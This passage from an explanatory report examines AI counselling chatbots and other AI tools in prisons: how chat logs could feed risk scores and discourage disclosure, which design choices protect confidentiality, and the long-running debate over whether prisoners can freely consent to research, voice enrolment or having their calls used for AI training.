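The chatbot's operator may keep a copy as well. ViaPath stresses that each ViaChat session starts with no memory of earlier ones, but it also logs the sessions "for quality assurance and ongoing improvement". The chatbot's lack of memory doesn't limit what the company's staff can read. Nine days after ViaChat's launch, ViaPath (2026) announced another product, which analyses prisoners' messages to give agencies "relationship and risk intelligence". Whether ViaPath may use chatbot logs in this way depends on its contracts with prisons, which prisoners don't normally see.

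The response depends on which staff get the alert. As with alerts from family calls, a nurse might visit him, while an officer might isolate him. The drug use could lead to a search, a urine test and a misconduct report.

All of this can change his risk score. On the invented list, an untreated drug problem is worth 4 points, which would raise his score from 11 to 15, in the high category. A misconduct report would add 2 more. PATTERN has no item for what someone tells a chatbot, but it counts misconduct reports. His words could also enter the file directly. Recidiviz's *Case Planning* describes an AI assistant that drafts plans for people leaving prison and cites their verbatim answers. The citations let staff check the draft against what the person said, but they would also keep his admission on file. Recidiviz says the assistant does not replace the agency's risk assessment.

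Prison doctors face the same conflict, but they can warn patients in advance about what must be reported, keep medical notes apart from disciplinary files and use judgement about what to write down. A chatbot can do these things only if the company and the prison have set it up that way.

The Ohio parole chatbot shows how a design can make the conflict worse. Its lead developer, Murat Ozer, said it would be "like their friend" to people on parole. But two of his colleagues were working on AI to detect when users were lying, and the system was to alert supervision officers in urgent cases. A chatbot that tests people for lies and reports to their parole officers is an informer, even if most of the reports are meant to help.

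### How fear of exposure spoils the score

Noel quotes a common saying that "there are no secrets in the joint". Once one man's words to a chatbot have led to a search or a higher security level, others will hear about it and keep to safe topics such as careers. The chatbot would then give generic advice to people who have hidden their main problem.

The score would also become less accurate. Suppose a prison holds 1,000 people, of whom 400 have a drug problem, and staff add points for any problem that prisoners disclose to the chatbot. Of the 400, 60% will reoffend, compared with 30% of the other 600. After prisoners learn how their disclosures are used, only 100 still mention the problem. Most of them are determined to get help, so 45% of them reoffend, while 65% of the 300 who keep quiet do.

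| What prisoners disclose | On file | People | Reoffend | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is candid | Drug problem | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Everyone is candid | No drug problem | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Most keep quiet | Drug problem | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Most keep quiet | No drug problem | 900 | 375 | 42% |

When prisoners answer candidly, the item separates higher-risk from lower-risk people well. Once most keep quiet, it hardly separates them at all, because it now records who asked for help. The 100 who asked also get extra points that the 300 riskier people avoid. These figures are invented, and a smaller loss of candour would do less damage. But the loss harms the security staff's own tool as well as the prisoners, so even a prison that cared only about accurate scores would have a reason to keep information from counselling out of them.

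Complete secrecy would also be wrong. If the man says he has saved up pills and will take them tonight, someone has to go to his cell. Human therapists break confidentiality when there is immediate danger, and most patients accept this exception because it is narrow and they know about it in advance.

### The case for a chatbot

The strongest argument for chatbots is the shortage of people to counsel prisoners. Adler estimates that the Los Angeles County jails alone hold almost 6,000 people with documented mental health needs on any given day. In *Could AI Improve Health Care for Incarcerated People?* (2026), Carlson reports that Lawrence Haber, a University of Colorado physician calling for research on AI in prison health care, hopes it could widen access. Carlson also cites experts who warn that biased algorithms could deepen prisoners' mistrust.

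Prisoners have the least access to help at night. The Massachusetts Department of Correction (2026) started an after-hours helpline in January that connects prisoners with health professionals through their tablets. In London's Thameside prison, the operator gave prisoners a device for anonymously messaging the crisis text service Shout from their cells. Mental Health Innovations' *We partner with Serco to deliver groundbreaking mental health pilot* reports 800 conversations since April 2023. These services show that prisons can offer help at night without AI. But each conversation needs a person, whereas the Kentucky jail's chatbot handled more sessions in one day than the Shout pilot had recorded in total. Most of the chatbot's sessions were probably far less serious.

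Some people also find a machine easier to talk to. A practitioner in New York told Adler's organisation that survivors of sexual violence often talk to a chatbot for days or weeks before they reach her, out of shame or distrust of official services. Ozer said that some people on parole are too shy to tell an officer what they would tell a chatbot. Prisoners have an extra reason to prefer a chatbot, since looking weak in front of others can be dangerous. But this advantage lasts only as long as they believe that nobody else, including staff, can read the conversations.

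Supporters can fairly compare a chatbot with having no counsellor, because that is the alternative for many prisoners. By that standard, even a mediocre chatbot may be worth having for help with loneliness, worry or planning a job search. In a crisis, however, a reassuring answer to a suicidal or delusional prisoner could be worse than no answer.

### Design choices the evidence bears on

The best-supported choice is to keep people involved. Experts at a 2024 UK government meeting saw good evidence that chatbots and apps help when they support the relationship between probation staff and offenders instead of replacing it, according to notes published in *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (Government Office for Science, October 2026). The Justice Speakers Institute likewise advises treatment courts, which supervise defendants while they get treatment, to have a licensed clinician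 deliver the therapy and to use AI as a supplement. The Therabot trial, in which researchers were ready to intervene, is consistent with both, although it did not compare supervised and unsupervised versions. AIDA, the booth that replaces a caseworker with a chatbot, goes against this advice.

However, supervision costs money, and Adler points out that a uniform requirement for human oversight could make chatbots unaffordable in the places with the fewest clinicians. A prison could limit the cost by having staff review only conversations that suggest a crisis, but then accurate crisis detection is crucial. Buyers can test it before signing a contract by running scripted conversations about suicide, delusions and drug use in prisoners' slang. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) advises agencies to require independent validation instead of trusting the seller,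 and to write audits, data rights and a right to cancel into the contract.

Crisis alerts should go to health staff, for the reasons the burglar's case illustrates. The evidence for this is indirect, since no trial has compared the two routes. For the rest of the conversation, the privacy group EPIC quotes advice from the National Institute of Justice that chatbots should "collect as little personal information as possible". Nova collects more than that, since it asks for a prison number even before answering a question about kangaroos. Shout accepts anonymous messages, which shows that a service can work without names, though anonymity makes it harder to send a nurse to the right cell.

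Erasing a chatbot's memory between sessions prevents it from detecting changes that a counsellor who remembers last week would notice, such as that a man is sleeping less and has stopped mentioning his daughter. A prison could keep the session history under the control of its health service, closed to security staff and to anyone who calculates risk scores.

Prisons that adopt chatbots in stages could also test how much confidentiality affects what prisoners disclose. Some units, chosen at random, would get a chatbot whose logs only health staff can read, and others would get one whose logs security staff can read too. A plain notice would tell users who can read their logs. Health staff would then count how many users in each group mention drugs or suicidal thoughts.

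## Surveys, cases and ethics of consent in prison

A plain notice about who can read a chatbot's logs helps a prisoner decide what to tell it, but doesn't give him a free choice about using it if refusing could delay his release. Since the 1970s, judges, philosophers and government commissions have argued about whether people in prison can freely agree to what prison authorities propose, mostly over medical experiments. The same question arises when prisons offer a chatbot, collect voice samples or let a company train AI on recorded calls.

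### Threats, offers and unfair bargains

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished three wrongs that people often confuse. Coercion is a threat to make someone worse off. Undue inducement is an offer that distorts someone's judgement. Exploitation is unfair gain from someone's weak position, and it can happen in a deal that benefits both sides.

Wertheimer and Miller argued in *Payment for research participation* (2008) that offering a benefit can never be coercive. On their account, A coerces B only if A threatens to violate B's rights or neglect a duty to B, and B has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A robber who says "your money or your life" meets both conditions. A patient whose surgeon truthfully tells him that he will die without an operation also has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon does not threaten his rights, so his consent is valid.

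An inducement is undue if it leads people to choose badly by their own standards, for example by ignoring a drug's long-term harm. An offer can be very tempting without doing this. Eric Chwang, in *Against Risk-Benefit Review of Prisoner Research* (2010), points out that a game-show contestant will always pick the car over the goat, and there is nothing wrong with that choice. A prisoner who joins a study to get a clean bed in a quiet room may be thinking clearly. If the bed is all he gets while the researcher gains a great deal, the problem is more likely to be exploitation.

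*How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) argues that Wertheimer's definition leaves out part of what people mean by coercion. Suppose a starving man accepts dangerous and degrading work from someone who has no duty to feed him. Nobody has threatened his rights, but he must serve another person's purposes or starve. Millum and Garnett call this coercion as subjection, which occurs when someone acts to avoid an outcome he finds unacceptable, another person has helped make that act the only way to avoid it, and that person has motives he does not share. They agree that his consent can still be valid, but they count the loss of freedom as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

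### When refusing a chatbot costs a point

On the invented points list from the start of this report, 15 points means high risk and 14 means medium. Suppose one prison takes a point off a man with 15 if he completes a course with a chatbot, and another adds a point to a man with 14 if he refuses the course. In both prisons, the man is rated medium risk if he takes the course and high risk if he doesn't.

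Taking off a point looks like an offer and adding one for refusing looks like a threat, although the choice is the same. On Wertheimer's account, whether it is an offer or a threat depends on what the prison owes the man. American prisoners have no constitutional right to parole, so a prison could argue that neither version threatens any right. But US prisons must provide necessary medical care, so a prison that owed him treatment for depression and offered it only through a chatbot might be withholding something he was entitled to. If refusers are no more likely to reoffend than other people, the extra point also overstates his risk, and the *Ewert* ruling gives Canadian prisons a duty to guard against such errors.

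The programme's history also matters. If a chatbot replaces a caseworker whose sessions earned the same point, a prisoner must now confide in a machine to get what he used to get by talking to a person. That is closer to a threat than adding a new course would be.

Undue inducement fits this case poorly, because wanting to go home is not an error of judgement. It would fit better if he overestimated what the point was worth, or believed without reason that using the chatbot would impress the parole board. Whether the deal is exploitative depends on who gains. If the company improves its product with his conversations and the prison saves a salary, while he gets generic advice, he has a fair complaint even if the advice helps a little. Subjection fits most easily, because he wants to go home, the prison has made using the chatbot his way to get there, and the prison may also want to save money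 or learn what he is thinking.

### Holmesburg and *Kaimowitz*

Between 1951 and 1974, Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments on men in Philadelphia's Holmesburg prison. He tested cosmetics for companies, and Dow Chemical paid him to apply dioxin, a toxic by-product of making weedkiller, to prisoners' skin. The men signed forms and earned far more than other prison jobs paid. Many were awaiting trial, so the money could help with bail. Allen Hornblum, a former trustee of the city's prison system, told their story in *Acres of Skin* (1998). The men joined without being threatened, but they were poor and confined, and often did not know what Kligman was putting on their skin.

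*Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* (1973) concerned a man whom the judges called John Doe. He had spent more than 17 years in Michigan institutions under a law on "criminal sexual psychopaths". Doctors wanted to destroy a small part of his brain to see whether this would reduce aggression. He signed a consent form and two committees approved the operation, but a legal aid lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, sued to stop it.

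The three judges said that consent requires competence, knowledge and voluntariness, and they found all three lacking. Long confinement had weakened the man's ability to decide. Doctors knew too little about the operation to explain the risks to him. And someone held indefinitely wants freedom above almost everything else, so he may agree to anything that seems to bring it closer. The state answered that 13 men at his former hospital had refused the surgery in writing, but the judges were unconvinced because nobody had shown how those refusals came about. The letters do show that some men could refuse, but not that this man agreed without pressure.

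The judges based their ruling on the operation's uncertain risk as well as the patient's confinement. They thought patients like John Doe might validly consent once the operation had become an accepted treatment, so the ruling did not mean that confined people can never consent. It came from a trial court and did not bind other courts.

### The research rules for prisoners

Congress asked a national commission to examine research on prisoners and other groups. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) describes the two positions the commission weighed in its 1976 report. One was that respecting prisoners means letting them volunteer like anyone else, and the other was that it means protecting them from exploitation and banning their participation where safeguards fail.

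Commissioners had visited Jackson State Prison in Michigan, which then had one of the largest prison medical research programmes. Participants said they felt well informed and free to withdraw, and prisoners who had not taken part did not object to the research. The commission still chose to protect prisoners, because it doubted that prisons offered the conditions for voluntary choice. It added that prisoners should have the chance to take part if those conditions improved.

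The federal rules that followed in 1978 limit research on prisoners to a few subjects, such as crime, prisons and conditions that particularly affect prisoners, or to studies likely to benefit the participants. The reviewing board must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. Rewards must not be so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. Parole boards must ignore whether someone took part, and researchers must tell each prisoner this in advance.

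The parole rule prohibits the bargain in the chatbot example, but JCOIN's *Carceral Research Policy Repository* describes these rules as applying to research that the federal government funds or conducts. A university using a federal grant to test a chatbot on 50 prisoners would have to ensure that refusing could not affect their parole. A prison that bought the same chatbot for 5,000 people as a routine service would not, even though it might know less about its effects.

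### Protection that became exclusion

The rules greatly reduced medical research in prisons, and with it prisoners' access to new treatments. In 1997 New York's prisons held an estimated 9,456 people with HIV, eight of whom were in clinical trials. *When Should Surgical Human Subject Research Involve Patients Who Are Incarcerated?* (Khan and Hoffman, 2025) lists trials' exclusion criteria and clinicians' bias among the barriers that still keep prisoners out of surgical studies.

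The Institute of Medicine proposed replacing the list of permitted research topics with a case-by-case comparison of risks and benefits. A medical trial would normally need some earlier evidence that the treatment was safe and effective, and no more than half of its participants could be prisoners. Researchers would also have to consult prisoners and staff from the planning stage. When the government revised its general research rules in 2017, it left the list in place.

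Limiting prisoners to half of a study's participants is meant to stop researchers from using them for convenience, since a study must offer reasonable terms to attract free people too. Chwang replies that a researcher could recruit prisoners and poor people outside prison and exploit both groups. He also argues that a good balance of risks and benefits cannot excuse coercion, so the remedy for coerced consent is better oversight of consent.

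A prison could apply the idea behind the limit when it buys AI. If free people choose to use a counselling chatbot, that is some evidence that it is worth using. A chatbot sold only to prisons lacks that evidence, because it has had no users who were free to choose something else.

### Losing privileges for refusing treatment

*McKune v. Lile* (2002) concerned how much pressure a prison may put on prisoners outside research. Robert Lile was in prison in Kansas for rape and nearing release. Staff ordered him into a treatment programme that required him to admit the crime and list his past sexual activities, including any crimes unknown to the police. They did not promise that prosecutors would not use his answers. If he refused, he would lose some visits, earnings and other privileges and move to a maximum-security unit.

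Lile argued that this violated his right not to incriminate himself. The US Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four. The four justices in the leading opinion thought the losses too mild to amount to compulsion, and noted that refusing would not lengthen his sentence or affect his eligibility for parole. A prisoner who risked his parole by refusing to tell a chatbot about unreported crimes would therefore have a stronger case than Lile. But the right covers only incriminating answers, so it would not help a prisoner who simply did not want to discuss his childhood with a chatbot.

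Kansas defended the pressure as a way to get men into treatment that would reduce reoffending. Karen Parhar and colleagues tested that idea in *Offender Coercion in Treatment* (2008), which pooled 129 studies. Compulsory treatment was generally ineffective, especially in custody, while voluntary treatment reduced reoffending in and out of prison. People who volunteer may already be more determined to change, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of choosing freely. Still, the results give prisons little reason to expect compulsory chatbot sessions to reduce reoffending.

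### How coerced prisoners say they feel

For *Coercion and informed consent in research involving prisoners* (2004), Moser, Arndt and colleagues described a hypothetical drug trial to 30 mentally ill prisoners and 30 healthy people outside prison. All but one of the prisoners understood it well enough to consent, though they scored lower than the comparison group on two aspects of decision-making. The prisoners' main reasons for being willing to take part in research included avoiding boredom, meeting someone new, helping society and appearing cooperative in the hope of better treatment. Moser and colleagues concluded that being in prison had influenced these decisions but that no one had been coerced.

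For *Voluntary Consent in Correctional Settings* (2011), Edens, Epstein and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people in prisons and community programmes in Texas and Florida about a hypothetical research project. On average, respondents reported little pressure that would affect their choice about taking part. But taking part in a hypothetical study couldn't get them a better cell or please an officer, so they may have underestimated how much such things would sway them.

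Interviews about real studies gave similar results. In *Exploitation of prisoners in clinical research* (Christopher, Stein and Johnson, 2016), a minority of 70 prisoners enrolled in six studies agreed with statements suggesting exploitation, and all but one thought prisoners should have more access to research. Paul Christopher's team also interviewed 55 participants, probably including some of the same people, and none felt coerced. According to *Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns*, a significant minority instead described pressure from staff and other prisoners not to join.

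Charles Lidz, one of the interviewers, acknowledges in The Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically?* that the sample was biased because it included only people who had agreed to take part. This matters less for detecting coercion than it seems, since people who were coerced would have joined, but it makes it harder to learn why others refused. A larger weakness is that prisoners who felt they had to please the authorities might also have felt they had to say they were happy. Chwang accepts that possibility but warns that nobody could disprove it if every satisfied answer counted as a sign of fear.

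In the same Hastings Center interview, Lidz responds to Keramet Reiter, who argues that prison conditions can make research coercive when a study offers treatment or meets basic needs that prisoners cannot otherwise meet. Lidz accepts that prisons treat people badly but thinks research should be judged only by what it does to them. That defence works better for an outside researcher than for a prison that decides what help is available and offers it only to people who use its chatbot.

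### Interviews about prison technology

Recent interviews about tablets and phones are much bleaker. Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) spoke with 12 formerly incarcerated people and five relatives in the Puget Sound region of Washington State for *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*. One former prisoner said of phone calls, email and music, "You give consent by being there." Another asked what else they could do when there was only one option.

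One participant remembered paying 50 cents a message to stay in touch while earning 18 to 21 cents an hour, so each message took two to three hours' work. Complaints rarely achieved anything, and some people became grateful for a system that harmed them, which one participant called "technology Stockholm syndrome". After release, a participant still hesitated before ordinary internet searches, wondering whether they were allowed.

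Eiger and colleagues recruited a small sample through advocacy groups and participants' acquaintances, so their results cannot show how common these feelings are. But the contrast with the medical surveys makes sense, because a prisoner who turns down a study usually carries on as before, while one who turns down the phone system may lose regular contact with his children.

The researchers' own decisions about payment show how hard it is to judge an inducement. Eiger and colleagues paid participants $35 an hour. Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, sent a paper questionnaire that took about 35 minutes to 31 people through groups that help them after release, and left them unpaid to avoid undue influence. On Wertheimer's account, $35 for an hour's conversation would hardly distort anyone's judgement, while asking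 people short of money to work for free carries some risk of exploitation. Both teams studied only people who had already been released, which spared current prisoners some risk but excluded their views.

### Recorded warnings as consent

US federal law generally forbids secretly recording a phone call unless one of the speakers consents. Judges have often inferred that consent from the warnings prisoners receive. In *United States v. Amen* (1987), a federal appeals court held that prisoners who had been told of the monitoring consented to it by using the phones. Judge Richard Posner was sceptical in *United States v. Feekes* (1989), writing that taking a risk is different from consenting to it. His court still allowed the recordings, under an exception for law enforcement officers doing their ordinary work.

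The courts' view fits Wertheimer's definition if a prisoner has no right to a private call, because the prison is then making him a conditional offer. But Millum and Garnett's objection applies fully, since the prison has closed off the other ways of talking to his family. Wilkins's *Prisoners Alarmed to Discover That a Startup Is Training an AI* quotes Bianca Tylek of Worth Rises calling the result "coercive consent".

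Posner's exception is a more candid justification than consent. If a prison records calls because it needs to prevent crimes, it has to show that the need is real. The Council of Europe's recommendation sets the same standard by limiting AI monitoring to what is strictly necessary. A prison that relies on consent can point to the warning and never explain what the monitoring achieves.

### Voice samples, old recordings and relatives

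Voice enrolment can be an explicit condition of phone access. John Dukes, a former prisoner at Sing Sing in New York, told The Intercept in 2019 that a counsellor had handed him a sheet of phrases to read into a phone, and that he would lose his phone access if he refused. With only a few months left to serve, he had to choose between talking to his family and protecting his privacy. Wilkins quotes his description of the voiceprint as "another part of myself that I had to give away".

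Enrolling voiceprints may have a fair purpose, such as stopping prisoners from stealing one another's phone accounts. But a PIN and a few security questions could protect the account of someone who did not want to give a voiceprint, though somewhat less conveniently. If someone steals a voiceprint, the prisoner also cannot replace it as they could a PIN.

A warning that staff may record a call does not cover using the recording to train AI. A prisoner who hears the warning can guess that an officer might listen, but before Securus began building its models in 2023, he could hardly have guessed that his call would help create a commercial product. Scripps News reports that the company also used texts and video calls. Prison Phone Justice says prisoners are probably unaware of this reuse, and cites Tylek's complaint that Securus charges them while collecting their data.

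Security is a weaker justification for using prison calls to train a general model. A prison may need to listen to a particular man's calls, but a company doesn't need his specifically to train such a model. It could ask for volunteers and pay them or give them free calls. Using the calls of people who are unpaid and cannot refuse, to make something the company can sell, comes close to exploitation even if no officer misuses a recording.

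Prisoners' relatives have little more choice than the prisoners do. A mother who answers hears the warning and can hang up, but then she can't talk to her son. Federal law does not require her consent if her son has consented, though some states require everyone's. A young child on the line cannot consent. Illinois requires private companies to get written permission before they collect a person's voiceprint, but it exempts contractors working for state and local government, so the law may not protect a family whose prison has hired one. In the voice-profiling plan described earlier, US immigration officials would use archived calls, so some of the people they profiled might never find out.

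### What would make a choice real

The argument that people in prison cannot consent starts from the prison's control over nearly everything they want. *Kaimowitz* shows how strong that argument can be when the hope of release influences an irreversible decision. The history of Holmesburg also gives good reason to distrust signed consent forms.

But taken literally, the argument goes too far. If prisoners could not consent to anything, someone else would have to approve their medical treatment, as parents do for small children, and a prisoner's refusal would carry no more weight than his agreement. Chwang uses medical treatment to show that a person with few options can still choose among them, and adds that an extra option increases his freedom. Prisoners made a similar point when they told the Institute of Medicine's committee that they wanted access to research. A prisoner who finds a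 chatbot helpful at three in the morning has good reason to resent a ban meant to protect his autonomy.

The better question is what happens to a person who says no. The table applies it to four uses of AI.

| Use | Likely cost of refusing | What a real choice would need |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling chatbot | A programme credit, in some prisons | Human counselling that earns the same credit |
| Voice enrolment | Phone access, in Dukes's account | Another way to prove identity |
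| Training on calls | Contact with family, if there is no opt-out | A separate yes or no, with the same price for calls |
| Monitoring calls for crime | Contact with family | None is likely, so the prison must justify it as compulsory |

How prisoners are asked for consent also matters. *Determining the Prevalence and Incidence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Prisons in England*, the plan for a Covid study, barred prison staff from taking consent, told prisoners that refusing would not affect their care or parole, and arranged for trained fellow prisoners to answer questions. *Variations in Psychopathy Dimensions Among Incarcerated Individuals Convicted of Violent Offenses*, a Romanian study, reports that prison psychologists gave out the questionnaires and each participant received three institutional credits, the usual reward for such activities. Refusing did not change anyone's status, but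 the credits gave prisoners who needed them a reason to join unrelated to the research.

People in prison have little reason to trust a promise that refusal is harmless if staff can see who refused. If 98 of 100 people in a unit accept a chatbot, an officer may suspect the other two of hiding something. The company providing the chatbot could keep the list of users and report only totals to the prison. Anyone who leaves a programme should also be able to have their voiceprint and conversations deleted. Deleting stored files is simple, but removing their influence from a trained model is much harder, so people should be asked for consent to training before it starts.

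Asking prisoners which tools they want would also give them more choice. The former prisoners whom Savage and colleagues surveyed wanted help explaining the parole board's psychological terms, recording what they had achieved inside and easing the work their families did for them. Savage and colleagues suggest building such tools for relatives to use outside, partly because prisons can delay or misuse tools that prisoners use directly. Relatives could also stop using a tool without a warden's permission.
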